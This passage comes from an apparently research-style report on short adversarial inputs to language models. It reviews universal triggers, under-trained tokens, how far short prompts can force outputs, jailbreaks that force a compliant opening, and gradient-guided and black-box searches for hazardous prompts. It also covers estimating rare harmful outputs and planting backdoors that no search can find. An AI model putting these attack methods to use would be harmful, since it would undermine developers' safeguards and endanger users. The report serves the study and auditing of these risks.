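The theorems apply less well to text than to images. The letters of English depend on one another, and a string of letters chosen independently is nonsense. If the only hazardous inputs were 10^53 coherent texts, they would make up one in 10^348 of all strings. That is far below one in 10^122, the fraction below which the formula for independent symbols gives no guarantee.

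Shafahi and colleagues proved a version that allows letters to depend on one another, but it fails for a related reason. We can apply it to text by giving each character an equal slice of the range from 0 to 1. Only about one string in 10^308 is coherent, so coherent texts are tightly clustered and U is at least 10^308. The formula then guarantees nothing unless an attacker changes at least 446 characters, but the text has only 280. Even with the highest count of coherent texts, one string in 10^219, the attacker would have to change 376.

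The theorem also applies only to a category that covers at most half of the space. If the two categories are "keeps its goals" and "abandons its goals", the harmless one presumably covers nearly all strings. At best, the theorem would then show that most hazardous texts are close to harmless ones, which is the reverse of what an attacker needs. Shafahi and colleagues mention that their limits may not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know". People do something similar, usually without harm, when they ignore a string that makes no sense.

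The theorems make no assumptions about how the classifier works, so they apply to a brain that sorts inputs as well as to a neural network. A brain's state changes from moment to moment, so the set of hazardous texts would have to be defined for one person at one time, or as the texts that affect that person with more than some stated probability. The larger obstacle is that the theorems need a lower limit on the density of hazardous texts, and the history of human reading gives only an upper limit. A lower limit has to come from actual examples or from knowledge of how the reader works. Both are much easier to get for language models, because researchers can test them millions of times and analyse their design mathematically.

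## Do short hazardous inputs exist for language models?

Short hazardous inputs exist for language models, and the shortest are a single token long. The clearest examples date from 2019 to 2024 and come from models much weaker than those of 2026, so they are better evidence that such inputs can exist than of how a current model would respond. The harm ranges from wrong answers or gibberish to text that the model's developers would never want it to write.

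### Triggers that work on any input

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text comes with them. The researchers found these triggers by using the models' gradients to decide which tokens to swap. Nobody had planted them during training.

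One of their models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Adding three words to the start of each positive review cut its accuracy on those reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. The search for these trigger words excluded words that express an opinion, so the trigger wasn't simply an insult. A single word reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, and ten words reduced it to 13 per cent. On another model, a meaningless four-character "word" reduced accuracy from 89.1 to 51.5 per cent, about as good as tossing a coin.

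The effect was even stronger on models that classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues put one ordinary English word in front of the second sentence. One model had correctly classified 89 per cent of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, but it labelled 99.43 per cent of them contradictions when the word was added. The same word reduced another model's accuracy on these pairs from 91 to 0.5 per cent, although the search for the word had not used that model.

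The trigger word very likely works because the models had learned to rely on words that appear in the second sentence of training examples far more often when the right answer is "contradiction". The trigger had the strongest such association. Wallace and colleagues then tried other strongly associated words without running the search, and three of these each brought one model's accuracy below 4 per cent. The reverse attack, used when the second sentence did contradict the first, was much weaker, and the best triggers lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models predict that one sentence follows from another partly from how many words they share, and a fixed trigger can't share words with every sentence.

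Models that answer questions about a paragraph had a similar weakness. The trigger was the false answer the attacker wanted, surrounded by a few other words. The model that the researchers attacked directly gave the false answer to 44 to 48 per cent of "who", "when" and "where" questions. When they cut each of these questions down to its question word, the triggers worked every time. The model apparently chose a name after "who" and a date after "when", and the trigger put a suitable one where the model would pick it.

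GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is the example closest to a modern chatbot. Six tokens of nonsense led it to write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and a larger version did so 58 per cent of the time. The trigger included the name of a racial group, but that name alone produced explicit racism in only 2 per cent of samples. Wallace and colleagues analysed the mechanism only for the other tasks, so it is unclear why this trigger works.

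It is also debatable whether GPT-2 abandoned any goal, since its developers had trained it to continue text, and people write racist text. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model with no further training in how to behave is easy to provoke. The GPT-2 result shows that six tokens can control what a model writes about, but not that they can overcome training to refuse.

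More recent work suggests that models from 2025 and 2026 still have hazardous inputs despite such training. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, take their proliferation as a sign that attackers rarely lack the computing power to find one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still describes universal triggers as a serious threat, although its experiments concern only the classification of opinions. Neither paper gives reason to think that six tokens would still be enough.

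### Tokens that a model never learned

A single token can disrupt a model for the much more mundane reason that it rarely or never appeared in the model's training text. Developers usually set a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often using a smaller and different collection of text. The standard method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. If one person's username appears often enough in that collection, it becomes a token of its own, but the training text may contain it rarely or not at all.

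A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts. If a token never appears in the training data, its input embedding stays close to its starting value or shrinks towards zero. The model therefore hasn't learned what to do with the token, and may respond to a prompt containing it with an invented answer or garbled text.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these under-trained tokens automatically. They ranked a model's tokens by how closely their embeddings resembled those of tokens known to be absent from training. They then tested the top 2 per cent with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model still gave it a probability below 1 per cent. To check that the ranking didn't miss many, they tested all 49,575 eligible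 tokens of one open model. They confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the top 2 per cent.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 |

Differences between models support this explanation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but different training text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's vocabulary and training text come from the same collection, and it has only ten under-trained tokens.

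Confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary, which gives a measured density for the very shortest inputs. But the test shows only that a model can't reproduce the token, and a model that malfunctions in this way hasn't necessarily acted against its developers' aims. Land and Bartolo mention the more serious possibility that attackers could use these tokens to get round a model's safeguards by taking it outside the range of its training.

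Their counts cover models released up to 2024, and the table shows that they differ so much between models that one model's count is a poor guide to another's. A model released in 2025 or 2026 will have the same fault if its developers built its vocabulary from text that doesn't match its training data. They could also have removed the fault, since the test for it is automatic and takes little compute.

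### How much ten tokens can control

Triggers and under-trained tokens are isolated examples. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested how much control short prompts give in general. They chose a next token in advance and searched for a prompt that would produce it. Each prompt was up to ten tokens long and was placed before a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens. It succeeded if the chosen token became the most probable one to follow the passage. Ten tokens of ordinary English are about 48 characters.

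They first chose the token that actually came next in the article. For all three models they tested, they found a prompt for at least 97 per cent of 5,000 passages. This is a fairly easy test, since a good model often ranks the real continuation highly. They then tried each of the model's 75 most likely next tokens for a passage, and succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time.

The hardest test tried to make the model produce tokens from the whole range, from the most likely to the least. On Falcon-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, prompts of ten tokens or fewer worked for 46 per cent of them. The vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so on a typical passage a short prompt could make any of roughly 30,000 tokens come next. Among these, unlikely tokens didn't need longer prompts than likely ones. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations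 into the most likely. All these figures are minimums, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

This kind of control extends to a model's stated preferences. If a model answers "Which of these two do you prefer?" with one word, whoever controls the next token controls the answer, and the prompt they use need not be visibly related to the question. But Bhargava and colleagues tested continuations of encyclopedia articles rather than questions like this one. Forcing a one-word answer also doesn't show that the model would act on that preference.

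Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many input tokens must be replaced to force a model to produce a chosen output. He used a very small model, with 70 million parameters, and a passage of 40 random tokens. He replaced the tokens at the start of the passage one by one, trying the whole vocabulary at each place, until the model continued with the exact sequence he had chosen. To succeed half the time, he had to replace about 12 tokens to force one output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. On average, he needed about eight input tokens for each output token.

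The two studies had surprisingly similar results. In one, 10 tokens forced an arbitrary next token 46 per cent of the time, and in the other, 12 tokens did so half the time, although one model was 100 times larger. Some of this similarity may be luck, because the studies used different passages and search methods.

If controlling one output token takes eight input tokens, a tweet of about 58 tokens could control only about seven, a phrase of five or six words. Fort used random tokens as targets, but he reports similar results from his first trials with natural language. His search chose tokens one at a time and never revised earlier choices, so a better search might need fewer input tokens.

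Fort's main experiments bypassed text altogether. He directly altered the activations, the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The number of output tokens he could force grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose activations he controlled:

t = κa

The number of input tokens the attacker controls is a, the longest output the attacker can force half the time is t, and κ is the ratio t/a, which is constant for a given model and type of input. On the smallest model, κ was about 0.12 for text and 24 for activations. On two larger models, κ for activations was over 100, so an attacker who controlled the activations of a single token could dictate more than 100 tokens of output.

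Activations give an attacker much more control than text because they carry far more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. In the smallest model, the activations for one token are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. That is about 500 times as much information, and it gave Fort about 200 times as much control. Text was more efficient per bit, taking about eight bits to control one bit of output, compared with 22 for activations. Fort finds this plausible because training prepares a model to respond to tokens, not arbitrary numbers.

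Text attacks are therefore weak mainly because text carries little information. This limit protects a model only if all its input arrives as text. Some systems insert images or retrieved documents directly as activations, which lets whoever supplies them pass in more information than text allows.

### What a short text cannot dictate

The length of a prompt limits how many different outputs prompts of that length can produce, however those prompts are found. There are at most 2^n prompts of n bits, so a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt can produce at most 2^n different outputs from them. If a model chooses its words partly at random, the same limit applies to the number of different probability distributions over outputs.

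There are 10^551 possible strings of 280 characters, so a tweet can carry at most 1,830 bits. Each output token takes 15.6 bits to specify, so even if every tweet produced a different output, some outputs longer than 117 tokens would have no tweet that produces them. There are about 10^940 possible outputs of 200 tokens, and at most one in 10^389 of them has a tweet that produces it. A coherent tweet carries only about 308 bits, so it can't single out an arbitrary coherent text much longer than itself.

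The bound limits how many outputs short texts can select, but not how long or harmful those outputs are. A six-word request can make a model recite a long poem because the poem is already stored in the model's parameters, so the request only has to identify it. Similarly, if a model were capable of a million distinct kinds of harmful behaviour, selecting one would take about 20 bits, which is less than the 31 bits that two tokens carry.

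The GPT-2 trigger's six tokens carry about 94 bits, far too few to specify a page of text. Wallace and colleagues thought it impossible to force a single fixed output whatever the user had written, so they aimed for racist content in general. GPT-2 could already write such text, so the trigger only had to elicit it.

Many jailbreaks also rely on behaviour the model already has. Jiang and Haghtalab describe how the attacker tries to force only the opening of a reply, a few words agreeing to help. The opening contains no harmful information, but a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, and it generates the harmful part from what it learned in training. Fort could force four random tokens with an input of 33 tokens, which would fit in a tweet. An opening that agrees to help should need fewer, because chatbots often write such openings.

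Short texts are much less useful to an attacker whose goal depends on information the model doesn't already have. To make a model send money to a particular account, for example, the text must include the account number or enough information for the model to work it out. That uses up some of the 280 characters, although an account number doesn't need many.

### Does theory guarantee that such inputs exist?

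The general theorems about concentration assume that some hazardous inputs exist. Two newer results are based on how language models work, and at first seem to show more.

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before anyone gives the model a prompt, the bad source has a weight of α, which is very small in a model with good safety training. A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If P₋(s) is the probability that the bad source would write the prompt s, and P₊(s) is the probability that the good one would, then:

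odds of the bad source after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million. A sentence that the bad source is 100 times as likely to write multiplies the odds of the bad source by 100, so three such sentences make the two sources about equally likely. A fourth raises the odds to 100 to one, and the model writes almost entirely like the bad source. If each sentence were only twice as likely to come from the bad source, reaching even odds would take 20 sentences.

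Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a prompt exists for any α above zero, and that longer prompts work more reliably. So if safety training makes bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, a prompt can still bring it back. They also prove that limiting the length of each message doesn't prevent this in a conversation, because the evidence builds up across messages.

Whether a tweet would be long enough depends on numbers that the theorem leaves open. Only three or four short sentences fit in 280 characters. The prompt has to be longer when α is smaller, and can be shorter when the bad source is more distinctive. Wolf and colleagues tested their account on the LLaMA models and found that the models' output moved towards that of the bad source as the prompt grew. They also saw early signs that a common form of safety training makes bad behaviour more distinctive. If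 so, the training makes bad behaviour rarer but each hazardous sentence more effective.

The main assumption is that a model behaves like such a mixture. The bad source also has to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes. Some text must fit the bad source much better than the good one. A nonzero probability of bad outputs isn't enough, because language models give every possible token at least a tiny probability.

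The other result doesn't depend on a mixture of sources. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all the possible settings of a model's parameters.

The proof works because each layer of such a model adds only a limited correction to its input. The correction is limited because the layer computes it from a copy of the input rescaled to a standard size. Suppose the input is a single number, the correction is never more than 5 in either direction, and we want an output of 100. An input of 95 gives at most 100, and an input of 105 gives at least 100. The output changes without jumps in between, so some input from 95 to 105 gives exactly 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends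 this argument to long lists of numbers. Since each layer can produce any output, so can a stack of them.

This holds whatever the layers have learned, so safety training can't change it. To demonstrate this, Jiang and Haghtalab got GPT-2 to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which could not have been in its training data.

But they did this by choosing the numbers inside the model, which a person typing a prompt can't do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each place in the prompt can hold only 50,000 of the infinitely many possible lists of numbers. If the example above allowed only multiples of 20 as inputs, there might be no input that gives 100. The theorem guarantees that some list of numbers works, but that list will almost never match a sequence of tokens.

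A text could still come close enough, since many slightly different results inside the model lead to the same next token, but the theorem doesn't show that any text does. It also doesn't cover ordinary use of a language model, where each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The counting bound rules out a guarantee of this kind for short texts, because there are more long outputs than short prompts, so some outputs have no short prompt that produces them.

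Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through text, and that even where an input must exist, finding it may take too much computation. The attacker also has to know the desired output already, so surjectivity alone doesn't help anyone extract information they don't have. Surjectivity is a more serious concern for robots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause harm.

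Neither theorem establishes that a hazardous text of 280 characters exists for a given model. Wolf and colleagues' result comes closer because it concerns actual text, and it could in principle give a length for a given model if someone measured that model's α and distinctiveness.

### Nonsense and coherent text

Most of the short inputs that researchers have found for language models are nonsense. The GPT-2 trigger is a jumble of word fragments, and many under-trained tokens are pieces of usernames or computer code. This is partly because of how people search. An algorithm that selects only for the strongest effect doesn't favor grammatical text, and there are far more meaningless strings than coherent ones.

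When Wallace and colleagues removed individual tokens from their question-answering triggers, the triggers always became weaker on the model they were designed for. But removing the right tokens raised one trigger's success rate on a different model from 50 to 73 per cent. Those tokens had apparently exploited quirks of the first model, while the rest exploited something the two models had in common. Random reorderings of the tokens usually worked badly, although the best of them did nearly as well as the original.

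Triggers can also look natural. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that fooled classifiers but read naturally to people, and concluded that such attacks are harder to detect than researchers had thought. It leaves open how best to balance a trigger's success against its quality, which suggests that natural wording makes triggers somewhat less effective. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* also aims for natural triggers, because simple checks can easily pick out ungrammatical ones.

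The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theory are coherent, and they work because they resemble what a badly behaved writer would say. Language models therefore seem to have two kinds of hazardous input, those that depend on their meaning and those that depend on an exact sequence of tokens. The second kind exploits details of a particular vocabulary and training run, so there is little reason to expect the same string to affect a human reader. A coherent text that works through its meaning is more plausibly hazardous to people, because both people and language models can understand it.

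## How rare are they for a language model, and what does it cost to find one?

Researchers found most of the known hazardous inputs for language models by deliberate search, so those examples don't show how common such inputs are. The direct way to measure the fraction of texts that are hazardous is to give the model randomly drawn texts and count the failures. This works only if the sample is much larger than one divided by that fraction. If one text in a million is hazardous, a sample of a million texts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

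Most language models choose their words partly at random, so counting hazardous texts also requires either a threshold, such as harm on at least half of all readings, or a model set to always give the same reply to the same text.

### Density depends on where the texts come from

The measurements closest to this report's question concern a mild harm. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) gave models random 40-token texts and measured how many led to at least 20,000 tokens of output. Such a long reply wastes computing power, so a text that causes one makes the model act against its operator's interests.

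Each text began as 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turned these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, and each point was replaced with the nearest token. The procedure doesn't favour grammatical text, but it defines an exact distribution, so different models can be tested on the same one.

| Model | Share of texts that led to at least 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1 (all 200 texts tested) |
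| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort tested | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.00034 |

Short inputs that cause this harm are common enough in this distribution to find by chance. When GPT-5.4 reached the limit, its hidden reasoning nearly always used up the whole allowance and the user got no visible text. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to interpret because the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the random texts.

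A model's density can differ greatly between distributions. When Eshra and colleagues built texts from the embeddings of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, 55 per cent of them led that model to write 20,000 tokens. When they used the small model's embeddings instead, 0.9 per cent did. Neither method gave consistently higher densities. They conclude that density depends on both the model and the distribution, and they warn against reading their figures as failure rates in ordinary use.

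Even texts with the same meaning can differ greatly in how likely they are to draw a harmful reply from a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure is too small to confirm by sampling, but the pattern appears in all the models they tested. So the expectation that most paraphrases of a hazardous text will also be hazardous seems only roughly true for language models.

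The distribution of texts that users will write matters most to a developer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to approximate it. The company takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested this on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, it finalized its predictions before looking at data from actual use.

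By the rule of three, a behaviour that appeared in none of 1.3 million conversations would probably have a rate below about 2 in a million. This bound helps estimate how often the behaviour would occur by accident, but it is much less useful for estimating the risk from an attacker, who can send texts that hardly any ordinary user would write.

### Estimating probabilities too small to count

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate a probability when random sampling finds no examples. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, set to output the most likely next token every time. For a target token t, they wanted the share of inputs x from a distribution D after which the model M outputs t:

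p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D

They ran the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight distributions to get reference values for the target tokens' probabilities, which were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times. In that many random inputs, a token with a probability of 10^-5 has about an even chance of never appearing, and one with a probability of 10^-9 has only one chance in 15,000 of appearing. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, which appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs.

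One approach is importance sampling. It draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which the target token comes up more often, and then corrects for the change:

p = average, over x drawn from q, of D(x)/q(x) × 1[M(x) = t]

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target token and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one input in a million produces the token under D, but one in ten does under q. Among 1,000 inputs from q, about 100 produce it. If each of these is 100,000 times as likely under q as under D, it gets a weight of 1/100,000, and the average over all 1,000 inputs is about one in a million, which matches the rate under D.

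Finding a suitable q is the hard part. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to work out which tokens raise the target's score, and sampled those tokens more often. Importance sampling is therefore a guided search with a correction that turns its results into a probability. If the search finds no successes, the estimate is zero.

Activation extrapolation avoids this problem because it doesn't need any successful inputs. Wu and Hilton ran the model on ordinary inputs and recorded the activations just before it chose its output. They split each set of activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combined the first part from one input with the remainder from another. The 65,536 inputs yield 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the number of inputs in the reference sample. Some combinations would make the model output the target token even if none of the 65,536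 inputs did. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, which isn't guaranteed.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and distributions without that adjustment. Importance sampling's estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, even though inputs that produce those tokens exist. Activation extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

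Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the estimate. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by its Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that searches in stages through activations instead of texts. It did better than extrapolation when they penalized errors in both directions about equally, although on the two-layer model the result depended on the exact score. When they penalized underestimates heavily, extrapolation did better because its errors were overestimates.

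These models are all tiny by 2026 standards, and a single output token is a much simpler target than a harmful reply. Some probabilities may also be too small for any of these methods to estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) compared several methods on simple networks with random parameters. When an event was too rare to appear in the sample, the best method calculated its probability from the network's structure. But for small enough probabilities, no method was significantly better than guessing zero.

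Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies to estimate how often a model would answer a fixed request harmfully. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting the original model's harmful answers, so 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. *Predicting rare LLM failures* reports a further large improvement on similar requests.

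Their results also show why testing a text once can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, only 1.6 per cent of the replies were harmful. When it wrote 10,000 replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that alignment training pushes bad responses towards the tails of the distribution of outputs, which makes them rare but not necessarily impossible.

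### Forecasting the worst of many texts

A developer may be able to test 1,000 texts before releasing a model that will receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the most dangerous text in the larger set from the smaller one. They assigned each text an elicitation probability, p, the probability that one reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A text that has never caused harm in testing can still have a p of one in a million, which a pass or fail result would not show.

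They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Statistical theory suggests that the highest scores in a large sample often follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of texts that score above s is a straight line:

ln Pr(ψ > s) = as + b

Here a is negative, since fewer texts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in their small set. To find the score that only one text in n exceeds, we set the share to 1/n, which gives:

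ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The formula implies that each time n grows tenfold, the exponent of pₙ shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst text in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^-4, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The worst text in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10^-2.67, or about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in a million about 6.5 per cent. We can also estimate, without finding any such text, that about one text in 2.4 billion would cause harm at least half the time.

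For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models would respond with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

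The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one.

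A single run of the model gives the probability of one exact sentence, but a reply can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or more replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a keyword that indicated the information was there. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

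These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of texts, and they assume that the later texts come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. An attacker has good reason to choose texts from a different distribution. The results don't justify extrapolating from 1,000 texts to 10^93, because the pattern may change long before then. A developer could use the method to estimate what to expect from next month's users, but not to determine whether a hazardous text exists anywhere in the space.

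### The cost of blind search

At a density of 10^-40, a blind search needs 10^40 tests on average. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 3 × 10^23 years, more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe.

| Density | Average number of tests | Average time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 3 × 10^-17 | 3 × 10^16 | about a year |
| 10^-27 | 10^27 | 32 billion years |
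| 10^-40 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^23 years |

The second row gives the rough upper limit that the history of human reading places on the density of hazardous texts among those people write. A year-long search has little chance of finding texts much rarer than that. Faster hardware hardly changes this, because a machine a thousand times as fast could find texts only a thousand times rarer. A billion tests a second is already a generous assumption, since people around the world send language models a few billion queries a day.

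An attacker gains far more by switching to a kind of text that is hazardous more often. If one kind is hazardous 10^30 times as often as ordinary English, switching to it raises the density of hazardous texts from 10^-40 to 10^-10, and the average wait at the same speed falls to ten seconds. It is hard to know which kind to switch to, but an attacker can use a guided search to try to learn this along the way.

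### How guided search shortens the wait

A combination lock with 40 dials and ten digits on each has 10^40 combinations, only one of which opens it. Someone who turns the dials at random can expect the wait given in the last row of the table. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, they can set the dials one at a time and open the lock in at most 400 tries. The clicks speed up the search by revealing partial success, even though the density of working combinations is the same.

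Weaker feedback still helps. If the lock clicks only when a whole group of four dials is right, each group takes at most 10,000 tries and the ten groups take at most 100,000. If it clicks only for groups of 20, the search takes up to 2 × 10^20 tries, or thousands of years at a billion tries a second. The length of the search therefore depends mainly on the largest step the searcher has to take without feedback.

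For language models, gradients can provide the feedback. The searcher chooses a score, such as the probability of a particular output, and computes how it would respond to small changes in each token's embedding. If g is the gradient at one place in the text, the effect of replacing the token there is roughly:

change in score ≈ g · (new embedding − old embedding)

A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million possible single-token replacements. Testing each one would take a million runs of the model, but one run and one gradient calculation can rank them all. The ranking is approximate because estimates based on the gradient are accurate for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. A search therefore tests the highest-ranked replacements before keeping any. It also needs access to the model's parameters, or to a surrogate that resembles the model closely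 enough.

Someone who can see only a model's replies can still search for texts that score progressively higher on a measure such as reply length. Eshra and colleagues did this in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 random texts and kept the 100 that led to the longest replies, all at least 878 tokens. They made 900 variations on those 100 texts, discarding any whose replies were shorter than 878 tokens, and again kept the top tenth. The threshold rose to 1,719 tokens, then to 8,118, and finally reached the target of 20,000.

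The same procedure gives an estimate of the density. Each stage keeps one text in ten, so the density is a product of probabilities that are large enough to measure:

density = (1/10)^k × share of the final set that reaches the target

The guided search took 1,000 tests plus 900 for each further factor of ten in rarity. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it took 3,700 tests, while a blind search at the estimated density would have found its first example after about 3,000 on average. For an event this common, guidance doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to find one example, though it does produce many more examples. Guidance saves tests when the event is rarer. At a density of 10^-8, the guided search would need about 8,200 tests and the blind one 100 million. At 10^-40, the guided search would need about 37,000, which would take about ten hours at one test a second.

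That last figure is an extrapolation, and probably a very optimistic one. Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counting in only four cases, all with fairly common events, and they make no claim about the accuracy of much smaller estimates. Reply length is also an unusually good score to guide a search, because it can rise gradually from 800 tokens to 20,000. A model either refuses or doesn't, but the elicitation probability of a harmful reply can rise a long way before anyone sees one. Anyone who can measure that probability can search for texts that raise it, and Angell and colleagues point out that their estimates could be used this way.

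Auditors use guided search to find faults before attackers do. Erik Jones and colleagues treated an audit as an optimization problem in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). The auditor describes a kind of failure, such as a harmless-looking prompt that leads to an abusive continuation. An algorithm adjusts the prompt and continuation together, one token at a time, until the pair fits the description and the model would produce that continuation from that prompt. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance what the model will write, so the search can find failures that nobody had thought to look for.

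A model can be trained to propose candidates. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), by Li, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and elsewhere, trained language models to write prompts likely to cause a described behaviour. The training rewarded prompts that worked and encouraged variety. Most of the work comes before the search, since the trained investigator can propose prompts for a new behaviour without starting over. Its prompts were readable English, unlike the jumbles that token-by-token searches tend to produce. They caused false statements 85 per cent of the time and overcame a model's safeguards for every request in a small set of standard tests.

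Investigators of this kind effectively provide a better distribution of prompts to sample from, because they have learned from human writing what persuades, confuses or misleads, and from practice what works on the target model. But they will mostly generate prompts similar to those in their training, so they could miss a hazardous text that resembles nothing anyone has written.

Forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a search budget. Jones, Tong and colleagues considered a tester choosing between a cheap model and a more capable, expensive one to write attack prompts. They used small samples to predict which model would find the more dangerous prompt for the same money. Their forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were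 right 79 per cent of the time. The gain is modest, but a search program could automate this choice.

### Triggers that no search finds

A guided search works only if texts close to a hazardous one score better than other texts, and someone who builds or trains a model can make sure they don't. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in a classifier so that no efficient search will find it.

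Their general construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone else can check the signature with a public key but can't forge one. The developer adds a component to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. Anyone without the secret key who found an input on which the altered classifier differed from the original would have forged a signature, so finding one by testing inputs must be at least as hard as forgery.

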